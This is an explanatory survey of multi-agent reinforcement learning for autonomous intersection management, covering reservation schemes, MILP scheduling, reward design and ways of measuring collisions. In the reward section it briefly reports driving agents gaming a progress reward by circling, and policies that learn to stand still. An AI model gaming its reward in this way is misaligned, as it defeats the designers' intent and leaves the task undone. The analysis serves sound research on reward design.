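# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles at intersections: methods, collisions and delay

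## Managing intersections without traffic lights, and the basics of reinforcement learning

Autonomous intersection management (AIM) coordinates individual vehicles through an intersection without traffic lights. It assumes connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs), which are self-driving vehicles that exchange messages with one another or with roadside equipment. Instead of giving the right of way to a whole stream of traffic, as a traffic light does, AIM gives it to each vehicle separately, and the vehicle adjusts its speed to use it. Researchers have worked on the problem for more than two decades, at first with hand-written rules and mathematical optimisation. Since about 2017 they have also used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator. When several vehicles learn in the same simulated intersection, the method is called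 multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL).

Evaluating a controller for an intersection without traffic lights requires measuring both collisions and delay, where delay is a vehicle's actual travel time minus the time it would need if unobstructed. Neither measure is very informative alone, since a controller could prevent every collision by never letting a vehicle enter, which would make the delay unlimited.

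### Conflict points

At an ordinary four-way intersection where traffic keeps to the right, each of the four approaches (the roads leading in) allows three movements: left, straight on and right. Qin, Ji and colleagues, in *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management*, count 32 conflict points among the motor vehicles making these twelve movements. Two paths cross at 16 of them, two paths merge at 8, and one path splits in two at the other 8. Left turns are involved in 12 of the 16 crossings. Where a path splits, vehicles mostly just need to keep their following distance, so right of way has to be settled at the remaining 24 points. Below, "conflict point" means a place where two paths cross or merge.

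Because vehicles have width and length, a conflict point is really a small area. Akbari and Thunberg (2025), in *Two-dimensional Decompositions of High-dimensional Configurations*, represent it geometrically by plotting $s_1$ against $s_2$, the distances that two vehicles have travelled along their fixed paths. Vehicle 1 is inside the shared area for some range of $s_1$, and vehicle 2 for some range of $s_2$, so the combinations in which both are inside form a rectangle. A safe crossing is a line that goes around this rectangle, and the side on which it passes determines which vehicle goes first. The rule is slightly stricter than necessary, since two vehicles could briefly share the area without touching, but it replaces a check on the shapes of moving bodies with a simpler check on where each vehicle is at each time.

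*Autonomous Intersection Management* (Abbas-Turki, Mualla and colleagues, 2023) treats two decisions as the core of the field: the order in which vehicles pass and the speed profile each one follows. A vehicle's best speed depends on its place in the order, and the best order depends on how soon each vehicle can physically clear the intersection.

### The reservation system

The classic solution comes from Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*. A program in each vehicle, the driver agent, books a passage with a program at the intersection, the intersection manager, much as a guest books a hotel room:

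1. The driver agent estimates when and how fast its vehicle will arrive. It sends these figures in a request, together with the vehicle's size, its acceleration limits and the turn it intends to make.
2. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of $n \times n$ tiles and simulates the vehicle's path across it, noting at each time step which tiles the vehicle would cover.
3. If another vehicle already holds one of those tiles at that moment, the trial fails. The manager tries a crossing at full acceleration first, and then one at constant speed.
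4. If either trial succeeds, the manager assigns the tiles for the times in question and sends a confirmation, which includes the acceleration the vehicle must follow. If both fail, it refuses, and the vehicle slows down and asks again.

A reservation is a slot in space and time, and no vehicle may enter the intersection without one. When two vehicles need the same slot, the earlier request wins under the first-come-first-served (FCFS) rule. Most research on autonomous intersection management (AIM) has adopted this rule, according to the survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020). FCFS is appealing partly because it needs little information. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) describes it as needing only the minimum required to run a reservation system.

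On its own, the rule did not work well even in simulation. A car stuck at the front of a queue could repeatedly lose its slot to cars behind it that expected to arrive at speed. Dresner and Stone therefore had the manager estimate each vehicle's distance as $v_a(t_a - t)$, its arrival speed times the time left until arrival. After refusing a vehicle, the manager also refuses requests from farther back in that lane until a vehicle in the lane gets a slot. A refused vehicle must wait before the manager will consider it again, for half a second or half the time left until its arrival, whichever is shorter. Lost messages cause only delay, because a vehicle that receives no reply acts as if it has no reservation.

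Average delay under FCFS never rose above 0.35 seconds in a custom simulator with three lanes in each direction, a speed limit of 25 metres per second and one vehicle in ten turning. In a simpler single-lane set-up, the heaviest traffic overwhelmed lights with fixed cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds, while a grid of four tiles added less than a tenth of a second of delay per vehicle. Lights that respond to traffic would probably have done better than the fixed-cycle ones, but the gap between those and the grid was very wide.

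AIM prevents collisions by design, since no two vehicles can hold the same tile at once. This works as long as vehicles keep to their reserved times within the safety margin, but real vehicles do not always manage that. Abbas-Turki and colleagues list ten tests of AIM with cars or miniature robots. Six used reservations, and three of those six reported collisions.

### What optimisation adds, and what it costs

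FCFS lets vehicles through in the order they request passage. An example from the same review shows why that matters. Three vehicles are in one lane and two in a conflicting lane. Vehicles from the same lane can follow each other at 2-second intervals. If the lanes alternate, with vehicles adjusting their speed in advance, each change of lane takes 3 seconds. If the vehicles are grouped by lane, so that one lane stops and waits for the other to empty, the single change takes 6 seconds. Alternating needs four gaps of 3 seconds, or 12 in all, and grouping needs 2 + 2 + 6 + 2, which is also 12. With a sixth vehicle in the second lane, alternating takes 15 seconds and grouping 14. With one vehicle fewer than the original five, alternating takes 9 seconds and grouping 10, so no fixed rule of precedence is best in all of these cases.

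Optimisation-based scheduling searches for the best order directly. Suppose vehicles $i$ and $j$ share a conflict point, enter it at times $t_i$ and $t_j$, and occupy it for $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ seconds. Then one of two conditions must hold:

$$t_j \ge t_i + \tau_i \quad \text{or} \quad t_i \ge t_j + \tau_j .$$

A yes/no variable records which of two vehicles crosses a conflict area first. *Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling* (2015) borrows this method from factory planning, where jobs compete for machines as vehicles here compete for conflict areas. If all the other constraints are linear, the result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a standard form that commercial solvers can handle. *Simulation Comparisons of Vehicle-based and Phase-based Traffic Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses a model by Levin and Rey that minimises the sum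 of all vehicles' exit times. *A Look at Motion Planning for AVs at an Intersection* (Krishnan, Govind Aadithya R and colleagues, 2018) points out that a conflict-point model can verify separation in continuous time, whereas a grid model checks its tiles only at discrete moments.

The trouble is the number of possible orders. If nobody overtakes within a lane, $L$ lanes holding $n_1, \dots, n_L$ vehicles allow

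$$\frac{(n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_L)!}{n_1!\, n_2! \cdots n_L!}$$

of them. Four lanes with three vehicles each give 369,600 orders, and with five vehicles each they give about 11.7 billion. Solvers do not try every order, but Abbas-Turki and colleagues report that exact MILP computing time still grows exponentially with vehicles and lanes, and each new arrival can overturn the plan. In practice engineers shrink the problem. A rolling horizon schedules only the nearest few vehicles and then solves again. Ashtiani, Fayazi and Vahidi (2020), in *Multi-Intersection Traffic Management for Autonomous Vehicles via Distributed Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, spread the load over a grid of nine intersections, each solving its own program and sharing the resulting access times with its neighbours.

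Slow computation is also a safety problem. Gunarathna, Karunasekara and colleagues (2022), in *Intelligent Autonomous Intersection Management*, observe that vehicles keep moving while the solver works, so the schedule may no longer be feasible when it arrives, or vehicles may have too little road left to meet it. They therefore train a controller offline, so that each decision takes only a quick pass through a neural network. A second reason to use learning is that conventional optimisation often depends on a precise model of the system, which is not always available (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2023, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*).

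Computing time is a weaker argument for reinforcement learning than papers on learning tend to suggest. Abbas-Turki and colleagues cite a dynamic-programming method whose running time is polynomial in the number of vehicles and exponential only in the number of lanes, which is fixed at a given intersection. Akbari and Thunberg avoid the joint problem, whose computing time grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, by solving a sequence of two-vehicle problems. For $N$ vehicles and $r$ conflict regions, one such sequence takes time proportional to $Nr^2$. The result is only near-optimal and depends on the order in which the method combines the vehicles, but the method beat MILP scheduling on both solution quality and speed without any learning.

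Plain reinforcement learning also gives up the separation constraint used in reservation systems and MILPs, where every accepted plan must keep vehicles apart at the conflict point. The controller is instead penalized for collisions and learns to avoid them more or less reliably, so its collision rate has to be measured.

### Reinforcement learning with one vehicle

Suppose a vehicle coming from the south has to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle from the north, whose behaviour is fixed. The learner, or agent, is the program that drives the left-turning vehicle. At each time step it receives a description of the situation, the state $s$, and chooses an action $a$, such as braking, holding speed or accelerating. The simulator then advances by, say, a tenth of a second and returns a new state and a number, the reward $r$. The designer might set a small penalty for every step spent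 waiting and a large one for a crash.

This arrangement is formally called a Markov decision process. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Donatus, Ter and colleagues, 2025) defines it as $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The designer must therefore include the vehicles' speeds in the state as well as their positions, because the same positions lead to different futures at different speeds.

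The agent's aim is to maximise the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The choice of $\gamma$ affects how strongly a vehicle avoids future crashes. Take a crash penalty of −100 that lies 20 steps, or two seconds, in the future. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it counts as about −82 when the vehicle makes its decision, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts as only −12, which the reward for saving a few seconds of waiting might outweigh. Choosing $\gamma$ is harder when a vehicle has goals with different time horizons. In the work of Gunarathna and colleagues, vehicles had to keep a safe gap to the car in front from moment to moment and also reach the intersection at an assigned time, which depends on the whole approach. They argue that a single discount factor serves one of these goals at the expense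 of the other.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ maps a state to an action or to a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning it is usually a neural network. A value function estimates the expected return. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. In the left-turn example, $Q$ for "accelerate" would be high while the oncoming car is far away and would drop sharply as it approaches. The agent can learn these estimates before a run ends, because the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. When its estimates don't satisfy this equation, the learning algorithm moves the estimated value of the state towards that sum.

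### Many vehicles learning at once

Now let the oncoming vehicle learn too, and add a third from the east that is going straight on. No vehicle sees everything, and all of them act at the same moment. The usual model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the notation of Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, it has seven elements. At this intersection they mean the following:

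- $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents, here the three vehicles.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of global states: the position, speed and intended movement of all three.
- $\mathcal{A}^i$ is the set of actions open to vehicle $i$. One choice from each vehicle makes up a joint action.
- $\mathcal{O}^i$ is the set of observations that vehicle $i$ can receive, such as its own speed and whatever its sensors and incoming messages tell it about the others.
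- $\mathcal{R}^i$ is the reward of vehicle $i$.
- $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability of the next global state, given the present one and the joint action.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, as before.

A full specification also needs a rule that determines what each vehicle observes in each state. The standard definition of a Dec-POMDP has one reward that all agents share, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow each agent its own. Under a shared reward, the left-turning vehicle gains by giving way whenever that helps the group. But the vehicle from the east takes the full penalty for a crash in which it had no part, and must learn from experience that its own driving was not at fault.

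One might hand the whole problem to a single controller that chooses the joint action. But with three actions per vehicle, ten vehicles have $3^{10}$, or 59,049, joint actions at every step. The opposite course is independent learning, in which each vehicle runs its own algorithm and treats the others as part of the scenery. Here the trouble is that the scenery changes. If each observation follows from the state, then the world as vehicle $i$ experiences it obeys

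$$P_i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi^j(a^j \mid o^j),$$

where $a^{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other vehicles. The policies $\pi^j$ appear on the right-hand side, so each time another vehicle learns something, the transition probabilities of vehicle $i$ shift. Early in training the oncoming car may brake timidly, and the left-turner learns that it is safe to go. The oncoming car then learns to keep its speed. The same observation and the same action now end in a crash, and the left-turner's value estimates describe an intersection that no longer exists. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

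Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the most common response. During training, a learned value function takes the observations and actions of all the vehicles as input. Including every action removes much of the instability, because the probability of the next state given the current state and all the actions, $\mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$, stays the same when the policies change. The gradient of this central value function is then used to train each vehicle's policy. Each policy takes only its own vehicle's observation as input, so the central value function is not needed on the road.

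Central training only partly solves this problem, because expected returns still depend on what the other vehicles will do later, and that behaviour is still changing. Hua and colleagues also object that a central trainer is expensive at large scale, requires sharing sensitive data, and creates a single point of failure. These objections matter most when real vehicles supply the training data, and mostly don't apply in a simulator, which already has all the information.

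### Three families of algorithms

Most algorithms applied to intersections fall into three families, which differ in what the network outputs and which data it can learn from. On-policy methods learn only from runs of the current policy, while off-policy methods can also use stored runs of older policies.

| Family | What chooses the action | Training data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based | The highest estimated $Q$ among the available actions | Usually off-policy | Deep Q-network (DQN); for several agents, QMIX |
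| On-policy policy-gradient | A policy network that gives action probabilities | Current policy only | Advantage actor-critic (A2C); proximal policy optimization (PPO) and its multi-agent form, MAPPO |
| Off-policy actor-critic | A policy network trained against a learned $Q$ | Stored past experience | Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its multi-agent form, MADDPG; twin delayed DDPG (TD3); soft actor-critic (SAC) |

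Value-based methods have to compare actions with one another, which is easy when the choices are "brake, hold, accelerate" but difficult when the acceleration can be any value in a continuous range. The other two families adjust a policy directly and can handle both discrete and continuous actions.

The categories overlap more than the table shows. A policy-gradient method makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected, as measured by the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. To estimate the advantage, PPO in practice trains a value network alongside the policy. This makes it an actor-critic method by the usual definition, with the policy as the actor and the value network as the critic. Donatus and colleagues accordingly list PPO under both policy-based and actor-critic methods, while Hua and colleagues list DDPG and SAC as policy-based.

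Whether a method reuses old data is the firmer distinction, and it matters more when many vehicles learn together. Zhang and colleagues note that off-policy methods need fewer simulated runs because they can use each run many times. But a run stored an hour ago records how the other vehicles drove then, so an algorithm that replays it is partly learning to respond to behaviour that has since changed.

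## Deciding who controls what: agents, observations, actions and rewards

Before any of these algorithms can run, a designer must decide what the agent is, what it observes, which actions it can take and what earns it reward. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried many ways of representing the traffic and the available actions, and found that the choice significantly affected how well their agent learned.

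### Who the agent is

A central agent controlling $N$ vehicles with $A$ actions each chooses among $A^N$ joint actions. An agent controlling a single vehicle chooses among only $A$ actions, but the result depends on what the other vehicles do at the same moment.

*Real-time Cooperative Vehicle Coordination at Unsignalized Road Intersections* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a central agent. Vehicles hand over control to a coordinator on a roadside unit, a computer with a radio beside the intersection. The coordinator collects their positions, speeds and intended turns and sends back driving instructions. Because one program plans for all the vehicles, several can be inside the intersection at once, provided their outlines, enlarged by a safety margin, never overlap. The design assumes that every instruction arrives without error or loss, so a radio fault would affect all the vehicles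 it controls.

Central control can be fast. Luo and colleagues' trained network responds within milliseconds. They compare it with an earlier controller that solved an optimisation problem at every step and took 1.76 seconds on average. A car at 10 metres per second travels nearly 18 metres in that time. The network can output one acceleration per vehicle, so it doesn't need to list all $A^N$ combinations, although training still has to find good ones. Because the network has a fixed number of inputs, the coordinator handles vehicles in batches, with a maximum number per lane, and starts the next batch when the current one has cleared the conflict area.

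A central agent can also cover more than one intersection. In *Fine-grained acceleration control for autonomous intersection management using deep reinforcement learning*, Mirzaei and Givargis (2017) have one agent set the acceleration of every vehicle in a rectangular zone of local streets. A single controller for a whole city would need too much computation and very fast communication, but vehicles far apart hardly affect one another, so the city can have many zones, each with its own agent. Two vehicles approaching the same boundary from opposite sides might collide, because neither agent takes account of the vehicle in the other zone. Mirzaei and Givargis propose overlapping the zones and adding a higher-level planner that decides where each vehicle enters and leaves them.

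The third option is one agent per vehicle, usually with a copy of the same neural network in each. Each copy does little computing, and traffic doesn't depend on a central machine. But two vehicles can both decide to go. *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore has vehicles exchange their intended decisions, after which a rule in each vehicle can change "go" to "stop". *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026) describes one hybrid, MAPS, in which a central network broadcasts four numbers that each vehicle's own network uses to choose its action.

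Separate agents collide more often as their number grows. In *IntNet*, Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026) trained vehicles that share their intentions by radio. No test episode with two vehicles had a collision, but 5.2% of episodes with ten vehicles had at least one, compared with 15.4% for an older communication method, IC3Net. Some increase is expected because an episode counts if any pair of vehicles collides, and two vehicles form one pair while ten form 45.

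### What the agent observes

A central agent usually receives the position and speed of every vehicle. Mirzaei and Givargis use four numbers per vehicle, two for position and two for speed. Most simple networks need an input of fixed length, but the number of vehicles keeps changing. Lifshits and colleagues reserve slots for a maximum number of vehicles and fill the empty ones with zeros. *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps the five most important vehicles, judged by how close they and the agent's own vehicle are to the area where their paths cross. In light traffic it fills the spare slots with imaginary stationary cars at the greatest distance. Limiting the input to five vehicles keeps the network small, but the agent cannot react to any vehicle outside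 those five.

Vehicles that decide for themselves can get similar information from messages. In Fan and colleagues' system, each record gives a vehicle's position, speed, acceleration, lane, intended movement, distance to the stop line and waiting time. Human-driven cars send nothing, so a roadside unit observes them and broadcasts their data. If a message is late or lost, the receiver keeps the last valid record. Two vehicles can therefore hold different records of a third and make incompatible decisions, even though both use the same policy.

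Whether messages help depends on what they contain. Parada and colleagues measured the share of test episodes in which all connected vehicles reached their destinations:

| Method at the intersection | Episodes in which all arrived |
|---|---|
| No communication | 65.3% |
| CommNet | 41.0% |
| IC3Net | 70.7% |
| MAGIC | 75.4% |
| IntNet | 89.7% |

Vehicles using CommNet, an early method for learned messages, did worse than vehicles that sent no messages. In IntNet, each vehicle sends a summary of its observation and its latest action probabilities, and a forecast of those probabilities for the next two steps. Using all possible links did not help either. The success rate was 86.3% with all of them and 88.2% with a scheduler that kept 41%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

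Onboard sensors work without a radio, but they cannot detect a car behind a parked lorry. IntNet combines its messages with a simulated laser scanner that sends out 64 rays and detects vehicles up to 80 metres away. *Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports three cars that learned to cross a stop-sign intersection from raw camera images, without communicating. This was a first demonstration on a new software platform, so it shows that learning from images is possible but provides little evidence about how safe it is.

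Kamran and colleagues add hidden areas to the agent's observation. For each crossing lane, the agent receives the distance to the nearest visible point and the speed limit there. The worst case is a car just beyond that point, driving at the limit. A cautious agent can then slow down for a car that may not exist, which adds delay but is the right response to a blocked view.

### What the agent chooses

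The broadest decision is the order in which vehicles cross. As the previous section showed, four lanes with three vehicles each allow 369,600 orders. An agent that chooses only which lane the next vehicle comes from has at most four options at a time and chooses twelve times. A conventional scheduler can then set entry times that keep vehicles apart at each conflict point. Donatus and colleagues list MA-DRLS, a learned multi-agent scheduler, as having much higher throughput and shorter waits than traffic lights in a custom simulator.

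A choice between stopping and going is almost as simple. Fan and colleagues let only the first vehicle in each lane decide, while those behind it follow the car in front. Their intersection has twelve incoming lanes, so there are at most $2^{12}$, or 4,096, joint actions, however long the queues become.

Another option is for the agent to choose a target speed. Kamran and colleagues' agent chooses twice a second between stopping, driving at 1 metre per second and driving at 5, and an ordinary controller operates the accelerator and brake. Deciding less often reduces computation and also gives future crashes more weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the −100 penalty from the earlier example, for a crash two seconds ahead, counts as −66 at two decisions a second, instead of −12 at ten.

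Continuous acceleration gives the finest control. A vehicle can slow slightly and pass just behind another without stopping, which is why Mirzaei and Givargis chose it for local streets. But safety then depends on the policy at every instant, and the policy has far more to learn.

Isele and colleagues compared several of these action sets, with one learning car among simulated human drivers. In "wait or go", the car is committed once it goes. A second set adds creeping forward, and a third lets the car accelerate, brake or hold its speed all the way across. The baseline was a time-to-collision rule, under which the car enters when the estimated time until a collision is above a threshold. They set the threshold as low as they could without causing a collision. Each cell below gives the share of runs that ended in a collision and the average time of the successful runs.

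| Situation | Time-to-collision rule | Wait or go | Wait, creep or go | Accelerate, brake or hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn, clear view | 0%, 6.5 s | 0.04%, 4.6 s | not tested | 0.47%, 5.5 s |
| Left turn across two lanes, clear view | 0%, 7.6 s | 0.01%, 5.4 s | not tested | 0.11%, 7.1 s |
| Six lanes, heavy traffic, clear view | 0%, 12.6 s | 0.84%, 7.9 s | not tested | 1.37%, 9.9 s |
| Left turn, 30 m obstacles | 0%, 28.6 s | 29.2%, 12.0 s | 7.1%, 11.7 s | 7.3%, 9.6 s |
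| Left turn, 90 m obstacles | 0%, 28.7 s | 27.9%, 30.8 s | 3.7%, 16.0 s | 13.8%, 10.3 s |

With a clear view, the simplest action set worked best in these three situations. The richer set did worse even though Isele and colleagues trained it for four times as many runs and gave it an extra input, the time to collision with each car. When obstacles blocked the view, "wait or go" was dangerous because the car could not edge forward to look. The baseline rule, which crept forward in those tests, avoided every collision but was slow. It crossed the six-lane road within the 20-second limit in only 39% of runs, compared with 98% for "wait or go". The blocked-view tests had twice the traffic and cars that never braked for the learner, so their rates are not comparable with those in the first three rows.

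A small action set is therefore a good starting point, as long as it includes the actions the vehicle needs to gather missing information.

### What earns reward

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this gives a near miss the same score as a comfortable crossing. Some designers make the penalty grow with the speed at impact. Others subtract reward whenever the time to collision becomes short, so the agent can learn from near misses as well as collisions.

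Kamran and colleagues go further and penalise any situation that could end badly. For each other vehicle $i$, they score whether the agent's car could still stop before the shared area ($R_{\text{stop},i}$) and whether it could leave the area before the other vehicle arrives ($R_{\text{leave},i}$). Both scores run from −1, unsafe, to 0, safe. One way out is enough, so the better score counts for each vehicle, and the most dangerous vehicle then determines the total:

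$$R_{\text{risk}} = \min_i \max(R_{\text{stop},i},\, R_{\text{leave},i}).$$

In their simulations this policy was safer than one trained only on crashes and successes, and less cautious than a hand-written rule.

A progress term helps because random driving rarely reaches the destination. Mirzaei and Givargis give a reward of 1 when all vehicles have arrived. Until then, they apply a penalty proportional to the vehicles' total distance from their destinations, so the reward rises as that distance falls. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe a common loophole in progress rewards, where an agent drives in circles and collects reward on each lap without ever arriving. Fan and colleagues subtract reward when a vehicle moves away from the stop line, which removes most of the gain from going back and forth.

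Fan and colleagues add penalties for new stops, low speed and long waits to the usual small penalty for each step of waiting. They also add a reward for giving way to a longer queue, because the waiting penalties alone would penalize necessary yielding.

Comfort terms mostly penalise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Learning Negotiating Behavior Between Cars in Intersections using Deep Q-Learning* (2018) subtracts $(j/j_{\max})^2\,\Delta\tau/\tau_m$ from the reward at each step, where $j$ is the jerk, $\Delta\tau$ the length of a step and $\tau_m$ the time limit. A car at maximum jerk for the whole run would lose 1 in total, as much as it could gain by crossing. The penalty for a collision is 2, so comfort has a large weight.

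### One vehicle's reward or the team's

With several learners, the designer also decides whose results count toward each reward. Under individual rewards, each vehicle's reward depends only on its own crossing, which makes it easy to learn which actions helped, but a vehicle loses nothing by making others brake. An average over all vehicles counts those losses but, like any shared reward, makes the effect of one vehicle's driving hard to pick out. Among ten vehicles, a step of waiting that lowers one vehicle's reward by 5 points lowers the average by half a point. Fan and colleagues average the vehicles' rewards and add a shared term that rises as vehicles clear the intersection and falls as queues form.

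A worst-case reward gives the team the score of its lowest-scoring member. Lifshits and colleagues train the central network of MAPS with this reward. Each vehicle gets +50 for crossing, −300 for a collision and −5 for any other step. Suppose that, in one step, two of three vehicles cross and the third stays where it is. The average reward is about 32, but the minimum is −5, the same as if none had crossed. If the third vehicle instead crashes into a car outside the team, the average is about −67 and the minimum is −300. The minimum thus gives the controller no incentive to sacrifice one vehicle for the others, but it ignores most of the good results.

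In their tests, every vehicle crossed in 100% of runs with the minimum and in 80% with the average. All runs used a single random seed, so some of that gap may be luck.

### How much risk one step is worth

The same weights imply a price for safety. Take one vehicle at the entrance, and ignore discounting. If it enters now with collision probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$50(1-p) - 300p = 50 - 350p.$$

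If it waits one step and then crosses safely, it gets $-5 + 50 = 45$. Entering now has the higher expected reward when $50 - 350p > 45$, or when $p$ is below $5/350$, which is 1 in 70. MAPS makes one decision per second, so a vehicle that maximises this reward should accept a collision risk of up to 1 in 70 to save one second.

If the next safe gap is ten seconds away, the acceptable risk rises to 1 in 7. Discounting also raises the acceptable risk because later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the one-step figure becomes about 1 in 64. These figures are upper limits on acceptable risk, and a vehicle that can find safe gaps will collide far less often.

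In general, with a reward $R$ for crossing, a collision penalty $C$ and a cost $c$ per step, the break-even risk is

$$p^* = \frac{c}{R + C}.$$

Only the ratios between the three numbers matter, so multiplying them all by ten changes nothing. Isele and colleagues used +1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of a fifth of a second. Although their collision penalty is far smaller than 300, the break-even collision risk is 1 in 1,100 per step, or 1 in 220 per second, which is about a third of the risk under the MAPS weights.

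The calculation counts only the vehicle's own loss. If the vehicle hits another that would otherwise have crossed safely, the other vehicle's reward also falls from +50 to −300. Adding or averaging the two vehicles' rewards therefore halves the break-even risk to 1 in 140.

Knox and colleagues applied a similar test to nine published reward functions for autonomous driving, with staying parked as the safe alternative. Seven gave a higher score to a drive that crashed halfway than to staying parked. They roughly estimated that even under the strictest of them, driving would score higher than staying parked for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American teenager.

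### Why a very large penalty can stop traffic

Raising the penalty from 300 to 3,000 lowers the break-even risk from 1 in 70 to 1 in 610. Lowering that risk to one in a million would take a penalty of about five million.

The trouble comes early in training, when the vehicle still drives badly. A MAPS run lasts at most 50 steps, so a vehicle that never enters loses 250. Entering at once is better than waiting out the clock if

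$$50 - (50 + C)p > -250, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{300}{50 + C}.$$

With a crash penalty of 300, entering the intersection gives a higher expected reward than standing still unless the vehicle crashes in more than 86% of its attempts. With a penalty of 3,000, the limit is just under 10%, so a vehicle early in training that crashes in 30% of its attempts does better by standing still. Once it has learned to stand still, it no longer gathers the experience it needs to learn to cross safely. It may therefore keep standing still, even though a well-trained vehicle would get a much higher reward by crossing.

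Mirzaei and Givargis found that large collision penalties made their agent so cautious that learning became impractically slow, and collisions still happened. They dropped the penalty and built an emergency stop into the simulator, so that a near collision caused delay. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports that its policy would brake to a standstill without a minimum speed, which was set low enough that a car could still avoid a collision by braking gently.

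Another solution is to raise the penalty as the driving improves. *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020), which trained vehicles to merge, raised the crash penalty steadily from 100 to 500 over the first 1,000 training updates. Knox and colleagues recommend the same approach, with a final penalty that reflects the risk people would accept on real roads. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

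The time limit also matters. If a MAPS run could last 100 steps, a car that never entered would lose 500 points, so crashing immediately would score better than waiting until the end. The 2018 deep Q-learning design, by contrast, subtracts only 0.1 when time runs out. It gives up to +1 for crossing and −2 for a collision, so a car that would crash in more than about 37% of its attempts scores better on average by waiting until time runs out than by entering at once.

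Han, Zhang and Meng (2026) warn in *Policy Optimality Measurement for Multi-Vehicle Decision-Making* that even a policy with a 100% success rate may have learned mainly to wait, causing long delays for everyone else.

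## Measuring collisions and delay

To tell a good policy from one that mainly waits or one that rushes, a reader needs to know what each collision or delay figure measures, what the researchers divided it by, and which vehicles they left out.

### Collisions per episode, per vehicle and per hour

Researchers use "collision rate" for at least three quantities. Suppose a test has $E$ episodes, or separate simulation runs, in which $V$ vehicles spend a total of $H$ hours on the simulated roads. If $C$ collisions occur, involving $V_c$ vehicles in $E_c$ different episodes, the rates are

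$$\frac{E_c}{E} \ \text{(per episode)}, \qquad \frac{V_c}{V} \ \text{(per vehicle)}, \qquad \frac{C}{H} \ \text{(per vehicle-hour)}.$$

The same driving can be reported as different collision rates, depending on the unit. If a test has 50 episodes of 100 vehicles each and two crashes of two cars each, four of the 5,000 vehicles collide, or 0.08%. The share of episodes with a crash is 4%, or 2% if both crashes happen in the same episode. If each vehicle spends 72 seconds on the roads, the total is 100 vehicle-hours and the rate is 0.02 collisions per vehicle-hour.

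The share of episodes with a collision rises with the number of vehicles per episode. If crashes happen independently at a rate of one per 2,500 vehicles, about 4% of 100-vehicle episodes will contain a crash, compared with about 33% of 1,000-vehicle episodes. Some researchers, including Lifshits and colleagues, end an episode at its first collision, which caps the count at one per episode and removes the remaining vehicles before they can crash or finish.

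If two controllers have the same number of crashes, the slower one has a lower crash rate per vehicle-hour because it keeps vehicles on the road for longer. The rate per vehicle is usually the most informative for an intersection, as long as researchers say whether they count crashes or the vehicles involved, since a two-car crash could count as one or two.

Collision rates should also be reported with a completion rate, the share of vehicles that leave the intersection before the test ends. If no vehicles collide but only 60% complete the crossing, the other 40% are still on the road when time runs out, probably because of gridlock. To reduce this risk, Fan and colleagues gave SIGN-MAPPO a rule for reconsidering rejected requests when every vehicle has been told to stop and queues persist.

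"Success rate" usually means the share of episodes in which all vehicles arrive without a collision, which is stricter than the share of individual vehicles that do. If each of ten vehicles independently has a 99% chance of arriving, all ten arrive in about 90% of episodes.

### How little a clean test proves

Lifshits and colleagues recorded no collisions in 100 test episodes with MAPS, against 35 and 31 for two earlier methods. MAPS was clearly safer than those methods in that test, but its true collision rate is much less certain, because a controller that crashes in 2% of episodes still has about a 13% chance of completing 100 without a collision.

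If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no collision in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

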